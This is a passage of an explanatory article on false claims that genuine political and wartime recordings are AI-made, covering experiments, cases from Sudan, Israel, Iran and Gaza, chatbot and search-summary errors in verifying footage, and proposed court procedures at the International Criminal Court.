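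Reaching voters may be harder. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes that the researchers offered at the end. Politicians can also answer a fact-check with another denial, and their supporters may not trust the organisation that published it. In the Dutch experiment, an invented fact-check damaged the credibility of a genuine video, so fact-checks can also help dishonest politicians if readers can't tell which ones are real.

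There is better evidence that fact-checks help the victims of fakes. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found that fake videos of sex, corruption or prejudice scandals harmed politicians' reputations and that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Text-only fakes did not harm their reputations. This supports the idea that video is more powerful than text, although the research WashU described found fake headlines as convincing as fake videos.

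### From a survey to a real scandal

In the American and German experiments on false denials, participants judged the politician within minutes of learning about a scandal. A real scandal may last for weeks, with new witnesses, recordings and replies from opponents. Independent evidence should make a false denial much less believable, as the calculation about the senator showed. Schiff and colleagues also removed news organisations' names and logos from their material, so participants could not use an outlet's reputation to decide whom to believe.

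Repeated coverage could make the original evidence more convincing even if it added nothing new. People tend to believe things they have seen before, and Schiff and colleagues' participants found half of their videos somewhat familiar. Grohmann and colleagues think this may explain why deepfake claims failed against those videos but succeeded against their own, which participants had not seen before. If so, calling a video fake should work better in the first hours of a scandal, which the German experiment resembles, than after the clip has been on the news for days, as in the American experiments.

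The Dutch experiment suggests that a late accusation can work too. Hameleers and Marquart showed some participants the false fact-check three days after the video, and it still made the video less credible. Among those who read it immediately, the effect lasted at least three days. But the participants were judging a little-known video that nobody was discussing, so they had no reason to hear about it again or to hear anyone defend it.

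The experiments may also understate the benefit for other reasons. The politicians in the American experiments had left politics, so nobody needed them to win. Supporters of a sitting president may be more eager for an excuse, although their opinions may also be so firm that neither the scandal nor the denial changes them. A current leader can also repeat a denial many times and have allies and friendly media repeat it. Offensive remarks are a fairly minor scandal, and people might respond differently to evidence of bribery.

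Persuading people that a video is fake may not fully repair the damage either. According to the headline of PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, deepfakes do this "even when viewers realize they are fake". A politician who passes off a genuine recording as a deepfake might still lose support because people remember what they saw.

The experiments also assigned false denials at random, but politicians choose when to use them. They are more likely to lie when the evidence is weak or the audience is friendly, so the tactic should work better for them than it does on average in an experiment. Some still misjudge their audience. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* describes a Sudanese politician who claimed that AI had been used to fake his voice. Most of the responses were distrustful, and some people replied that he was too unimportant for anyone to bother.

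## Documented cases of doubt about AI used in politics and war

On 1 September 2025, a video spread online of someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of a second-floor window at the White House. An official said it showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance", Time reported. At a press conference hours later, Donald Trump said that the windows were sealed and that the video was "probably AI-generated", according to Smith (2025). He then said, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

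Newsday asked Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, to assess the video. He found the shadows physically consistent and saw none of the digital watermarks that some AI tools add. The official's explanation is stronger evidence, since many AI videos carry no watermark. The White House did not reply when a reporter asked about the contradiction.

Trump had little to gain from calling the video AI-made, because it showed only maintenance work, at a time when rumours about his health were already drawing attention to the White House. In the experiments on false denials, politicians were trying to escape a scandal. The case shows that a president will call a real video AI-made even after his own staff have confirmed it, but it does not show whether the excuse would have protected him from a more serious accusation.

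In Ghana's 2024 election, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a recording of his own campaign speech had been doctored. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes the recording as authentic and reports no effect on the candidate's support. WITNESS is a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence and runs a service that helps fact-checkers and journalists analyse suspected deepfakes.

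Emmanuel Macron's case is harder to classify because he was partly right. On 21 October 2026, four days after protests in France turned into riots, he complained in Doha about foreign manipulation and AI-made images of the unrest, and criticised Trump directly (Boero, 2026, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*). Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, used AI detection tools to show that at least one popular image, of two pensioners stripped to their underwear, was synthetic.

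But real violence had taken place too, and Macron did not say which images he meant. Popular AI (2026), a commentator's newsletter, objects in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that this leaves genuine recordings of the riots open to doubt. The objection is fair, because a fact-checker can refute a false claim about one video, as Farid did with the White House window, but nobody can refute the statement that some images of a riot are fake. Alfonso Dastis gave the same kind of answer about Catalonia in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes.

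### How Sudanese commenters judged a fake and a genuine recording

None of these reports recorded how the audience reacted. The best source on that is *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025), which compares comments on X under two posts about the war in Sudan. The war broke out in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by a man commonly known as Hemedti.

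Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, published one of the posts in March 2024. It contained a recording in which Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians and tell soldiers to occupy their homes. Sudanese fact-checkers found that AI had generated it. The other post came from Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, in July 2023. Someone had leaked a genuine recording of a conversation in which he and two other men made embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol replied that his opponents had made the recording with AI, and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased".

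Mohamed collected about 100 of the most-liked comments under each post, labelled each by whether its writer trusted the post, and gave each distrustful comment one to three further labels for its reasons. People who distrusted Gould rejected a fake or the story he told about it, whereas people who distrusted Ardol accepted a real recording as genuine.

| | Gould's post (fake recording) | Ardol's post (genuine recording, called AI) |
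|---|---|---|
| Comments examined | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Reasons that concerned the source | 37% | 16.4% |
| Reasons that concerned AI | 10.3% | 35.2% |

Most commenters rightly rejected the fake, but few did so because they noticed signs of AI. Some pointed out that Gould was an outsider or accused him of working for the RSF, and one blamed his "Jewish media friends", a prejudice that would have led the same person to reject a true report. Others declared their support for the army or corrected Gould's claim that Burhan led the Muslim Brotherhood.

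The study reports that 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. However, many comments gave more than one reason, and the percentages for all the reasons add up to 100, so they must be shares of reasons, not of comments. The published figures fit a total of 146 reasons in 87 distrustful comments, with 15 of the reasons about AI. If so, about 17% of the distrustful comments mentioned AI or fabrication. Mohamed's conclusion still holds, because commenters cited the source more than three times as often.

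The fake seems to have deceived more people than the 9.4% who trusted the post. About 24 other comments, grouped under a separate label, disputed Gould's story but accepted the recording, or at least did not question it. One commenter argued that the buildings Burhan mentioned stood near military sites, so the army had better use them before the RSF bombed them. Together with the ten or so comments that trusted the post, these make up roughly a third of the total. These commenters rejected Gould's conclusion out of hostility to him, without recognizing that Burhan had never said the words.

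Ardol's denial persuaded almost none of these commenters. Two accepted it and three were unsure. Nearly half of those who rejected it argued that AI could not have made the recording, because it had three men talking over one another, local slang, private jokes and a satellite navigation device in the background. That argument was sensible in 2023, but listeners will have less reason to rely on it as AI audio improves. A politician who made the same denial today might persuade more people.

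The two posts differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Ardol's post was about AI and Gould's was not, so it is unsurprising that more people discussed AI under Ardol's. Mohamed also warns that people who comment may be more political than people who only read, and that X may have shown each post mainly to users likely to react to it. Someone Ardol had quietly persuaded would probably not have commented.

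### Leaders who had trouble proving they were alive

A false claim of AI use was much more widely believed in Sudan, where many people wanted it to be true. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti was dead. When he appeared in new videos, they said the man on screen was AI-made, a double or even a robot, and some prominent politicians repeated the claim that he had died. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later questioned 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest doubted it or were not sure.

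That is a far better result for the deniers than Ardol's two comments out of 105. Mohamed attributes it to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Some Sudanese saw Hemedti's death as a punishment he deserved, and others hoped it would end the war. A third of the people Beam Reports surveyed said the news had made them happy. But the 47.4% who were not convinced include people who thought they were seeing a double, so suspicion of AI does not account for all of them. It is also unclear what the army gained, since the RSF kept fighting under Hemedti and half the viewers recognized that he was alive.

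In March 2026, in the second week of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a rumour spread that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces how the rumour grew from a false report about his brother on 9 March. Netanyahu then missed a meeting, and on 12 March he gave a televised briefing. One blurry frame seemed to show six fingers on his hand, though sharper copies showed five. Extra fingers used to be a common fault in AI images, so people took the frame as proof that he was dead and that the government was faking his appearances.

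On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself buying coffee near Jerusalem, in which he held up his hands and joked about the rumour of his death. The next day Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article calling this video fake as well. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the article listed supposed errors and reproduced a screenshot from an AI detector.

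Anyone who wants such a screenshot can probably get one. Suppose that each AI detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos, and that different detectors make their mistakes independently. If 20 sceptics each try a different detector on the same genuine video, the chance that at least one gets the result "fake" is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Only a sceptic who gets that result has a reason to post it. Experts who used such tools more carefully did not fully agree either. Farid's company found no sign of AI in the café video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results for Netanyahu's videos.

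Ordinary evidence resolved the doubts about Netanyahu's café video. The café published its own photographs of the visit, which served the same purpose as the second witness in the example of the senator, because a forger would have had to fake them too. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same room from September 2025. Sceptics had claimed that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but the Northwestern researchers read it as 2026.

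BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, concluded that the more evidence Israeli prime minister Netanyahu produced that he was alive, the less people believed him, but nobody measured this. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, a total that must include jokes and denials. Iran's visible gain was modest. Netanyahu spent part of three consecutive days of a war showing that he was alive, ending with a video in which the American ambassador shook his hand and they counted his fingers.

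### Denials from every side in wartime

Accounts of the liar's dividend usually describe a powerful person who escapes blame by dismissing real evidence as fake. In war, opponents of governments and people with no political position have also claimed that evidence was fake.

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph from Minab in southern Iran, where American strikes hit a primary school on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a picture of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some accounts run by Iranian opponents of the regime abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. The Iranian state had for decades dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and its critics were now doing the same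 to evidence it presented. If anyone benefited, it was the United States, which had not made the claim, while parents had to show that their children were dead.

In April 2024, someone used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then circulated the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-made. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. Unlike Ardol, these accusers had a fake picture to present as evidence for their false claim.

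Supporters of the Palestinians also made a false accusation of AI use. In May 2025, a video appeared of people cheering as they waited for food at a site of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had American and Israeli backing. Social media users called the video AI-generated, but Farid found no evidence of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider it propaganda that gave a misleading impression of how Palestinians saw the foundation. If they are right, the critics had good reason to distrust the video. They could have asked who filmed it and what had been left out, but they disputed the footage itself, which made it easy for the foundation's defenders to answer them.

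People who aren't spreading propaganda can also be mistaken for AI creations. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza by the war, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users decided that he was AI-generated. He spent hours arguing that he was real. The users had pointed to garbled English on his blanket, which looked like the nonsense lettering that image generators used to produce, but misspelled English is also common on cheap textiles.

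These suspicions have some basis. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, as saying that the 2026 war might already have set a record for viral AI-made images in a conflict. He said this on 4 March, four days after the war began. This is a good reason to be more careful with a dramatic picture from Iran than with one from an ordinary week.

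Alimardani and Rigot argue that a fake can serve the guilty even after it has been exposed. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-made image of bloody streets in Tehran, which he said showed the regime's killing of protesters in January. Fact-checkers debunked it. According to Alimardani and Rigot, the debunked image gave the regime grounds to call all evidence of the January killings suspect, and a lie needs only to "create an interval of doubt" to succeed. This is plausible, since the killings were real and people inside Iran had risked arrest to photograph even the blood on a pavement. But the article cites no statement in which the regime used the image, and no survey of whether it led anyone to doubt the massacre.

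It also describes how the doubt harmed the government that spread it. In June 2025, during earlier Israeli and American attacks, some Iranians assumed that the regime was inventing civilian deaths, because it had lied to them so often. They believed the strikes were dangerous only when they saw the damage themselves. Others could not tell whether Israel's evacuation warnings were real, and AI-made emergency alerts circulated alongside official ones. Arendt thought that a government could do what it liked with people who believed nothing, but Iran's government could not convince these people that they were in real danger.

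### When an AI answer is the source of the doubt

During the rumours about Netanyahu, many X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether his videos were real. On 13 March, a Grok answer described six fingers on his hand as "a classic AI artifact" and said a search had found no matching video from any mainstream outlet. Two days later, another answer called the café video a deepfake. NDTV quotes its explanation: "The original post explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI."

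A user had claimed on X that the video came from a secret AI model, and Grok repeated this as a finding, so the only evidence it gave was the accusation itself. Hagin pointed out to Nilsson-Julien that the video would have required the most advanced AI model ever made, and that nobody had offered proof of one. Grok's other answers contradicted one another and gave different reasons, such as the level of the coffee in the cup.

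This is the most direct documented link between errors in AI answers and political doubt. Grok gave false answers about a real video, and those answers circulated publicly and supported a story that Iranian state media were promoting. The Revolutionary Guards' news agency did not need Grok to promote the story, because its article cited a detector and the rumour was already several days old when Grok gave the first of these answers. Grok probably helped to keep the story going, but nobody has shown how many people believed it because of Grok.

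Google's AI search summaries have made a related mistake. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports what happened when its fact-checkers took stills from misleading videos they had already investigated and looked them up with Google Lens, which searches by image. For at least ten clips, the summary above the results contained a false claim or failed to recognise that the footage was not genuine. Four of the summaries gave real footage the same false place or date as the posts that had misled people:

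| What the footage showed | What the summary said it showed |
|---|---|
| A crowd on a beach in Goa, India | People on the beach at Dover, where posts claimed asylum seekers were landing |
| A plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 | The Air India plane that crashed in June 2025 |
| A mosque on fire in Indonesia | A mosque on fire in Barcelona |
| Palestinian flags in a crowd in December 2023 | The funeral of Pope Francis in April 2025 |

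Google told Full Fact that the fault lay in the search results, not the summaries. The search had found web pages and social media posts that showed the same picture with a false caption, and the summary had used the caption. Grok's answer about the café was circular in the same way. This happens whenever a rumour is the main thing written about a picture, much as planted falsehoods fill gaps in ordinary search results, and people who try to check the picture are the most likely to encounter it.

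These summaries mislead people about what a video shows, and do not tell them to doubt it. The doubt may come later, if users learn that the "Dover" video came from Goa and start to wonder about real footage of the Channel. Full Fact did not test that. It also chose clips that had already fooled people, so ten failures cannot become an error rate, and the summaries changed from one search to the next. (Full Fact has received funding from Google, which it discloses.)

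Chatbots also mistake fabricated images for real ones. In June 2025 an AI-made video of a bombed airport received almost seven million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok about it. Michigan Public (2025) found that some answers said the video probably showed real damage and others said it was probably not authentic, sometimes within minutes of each other. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots misidentify images they created* describes cases in which AI systems accepted fabricated photographs as real, including some they had made themselves. It also reports that in a review at Columbia University, seven leading systems could not verify any of ten authentic news photographs. Failing to verify a photograph is a milder error than calling it fake, but a user who asks whether it is real may not notice the difference.

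If the answers vary this much, people can keep asking until they get the one they want. A supporter of either side in a war could have got a Grok answer in favour of almost any view of the airport video.

People who correct posts can also mistake real footage for fake. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' worry that American voters in the 2026 midterms would begin to doubt what was real. That month, users of X wrote a correction, known as a community note, that called a video of the actor Mel Gibson fake. In the video he criticised two California Democrats, Governor Gavin Newsom and Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the recording to the summer of 2025, found news coverage of his remarks from the time, and ran the video through six detection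 tools, all of which classified it as real. The coverage is better evidence than the tools' results, given how detectors performed on Netanyahu. There is no sign that Newsom or Bass had anything to do with the note or gained from it.

### Challenges to recordings in court

Courts, unlike politicians, have to decide whether a recording is reliable. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, faces this problem more often than most courts because its evidence increasingly comes from phones and social media. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, in a case that drew heavily on videos posted online. Dashti expects that a commander in that position will eventually claim that someone cloned his voice, but no judges at the court have yet ruled on such an objection.

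The objection can be useful to the accused even if it fails, because it can delay the trial. But judges cannot simply demand that the accused prove the video is fake, because the court's statute forbids them to shift the burden of proof. Dashti proposes a procedure in three steps:

1. The side that offers a recording explains where it came from, how investigators preserved it and whether anyone edited it with AI.
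2. The side that objects gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a conflict between a file's history and the account of how it was made. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough.
3. If the reason is good enough, the judges order a closer review. They can call experts, ask for other evidence, give the recording less weight or exclude it.

The accused must give a reason at the second step but does not have to prove anything. Dashti compares this to the existing rule that defendants must give advance notice of an alibi, which does not require them to prove their innocence. The same standard would apply to prosecutors who call the defence's evidence fake.

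Poor defendants may face forged evidence and have no means of examining it. Dashti argues that judges should therefore not dismiss an objection as vague when the other side holds the original file. He also argues that a missing digital signature should normally count neither for nor against a recording, since wartime witnesses use whatever phone they have. Otherwise, the use of signatures might lead people to distrust genuine footage that lacks one. Even so, records of how a file was stored can prove to judges that nobody changed it after investigators collected it, but not that it was genuine when someone first uploaded it.

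Ardol's denial and Macron's remark about unnamed images would both have been hard to defend under the second step. Journalists, unlike voters, can impose such a rule by declining to report that a politician calls a video fake until he says what is wrong with it.

### How often real material gets called AI-made

About a third of the cases sent to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, WITNESS's service for suspected deepfakes, involve authentic material that somebody has wrongly called AI-made.

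People send the service only material that is already in dispute, so the figure does not mean that a third of all genuine recordings are falsely called fake. In a country with 1,000 political recordings, 50 of them fake, people might submit 20 of the fakes and 10 of the 950 genuine recordings. A third of the cases would then be genuine, although only about 1% of the genuine recordings had come under suspicion. The genuine share would rise if fakes became rarer, even if nobody made more false accusations.

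The count also doesn't show how often politicians lie. WITNESS attributes the false labels to "political actors or confused audiences" in its comment on elections, but in a text on humanitarian work, WITNESS (2026) describes a third of its cases as the liar's dividend or plausible deniability, in which people deny that an event occurred. The first description is safer, because many of the people who doubted Netanyahu's coffee or Saeed Ismail's blanket were mistaken and had nothing to hide. A count that separated them from politicians like Ardol would be much more informative. WITNESS also campaigns for better protection of video evidence, and Alimardani works there, so the count and the article on denial in war are not independent.

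WITNESS thinks politicians can easily dismiss genuine audio as fake, because detection tools often struggle with it and listeners generally cannot hear the difference. In 2025 its experts analysed alleged phone calls connected with elections in Bolivia and Iraq. Leaked calls tend to be hard to check because the sound quality is poor, people interrupt each other, and the tools were trained on few examples of the language or accent. A politician who says that such a call is fake may not be contradicted for some time. The leaked conversation in Sudan was unusual in that listeners recognised the voices, the jokes and the way the men talked.

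Even a complete list of known cases would give a distorted picture of how often politicians succeed in passing off real recordings as fake. Failures are probably more common than the record suggests, because a local politician's denial that nobody believes may never be reported outside the town. The record also omits false denials that were never exposed. If a politician convinced the fact-checkers too, they would have listed the genuine recording as a deepfake and the politician as its victim. In other cases, nobody has been able to verify whether the recording is real.

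The cases also don't show whether a denial helped politically, because they offer no comparison with what would have happened without it. Even if polls had shown Ardol's support holding steady after July 2023, he might have done just as well by saying nothing, and if his support had fallen, it might have fallen further without the denial. The war, which had begun three months earlier, was also changing Sudanese opinion.

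Researchers could learn more from real cases by logging every public claim that a recording is AI-made on the day someone makes it, before anyone knows whether the claim is true, and then following the checks, news coverage and polls. This would capture the failures as well as the successes. It would also show how long a typical denial stands before someone refutes it, which matters a good deal if the recording appears two days before an election.
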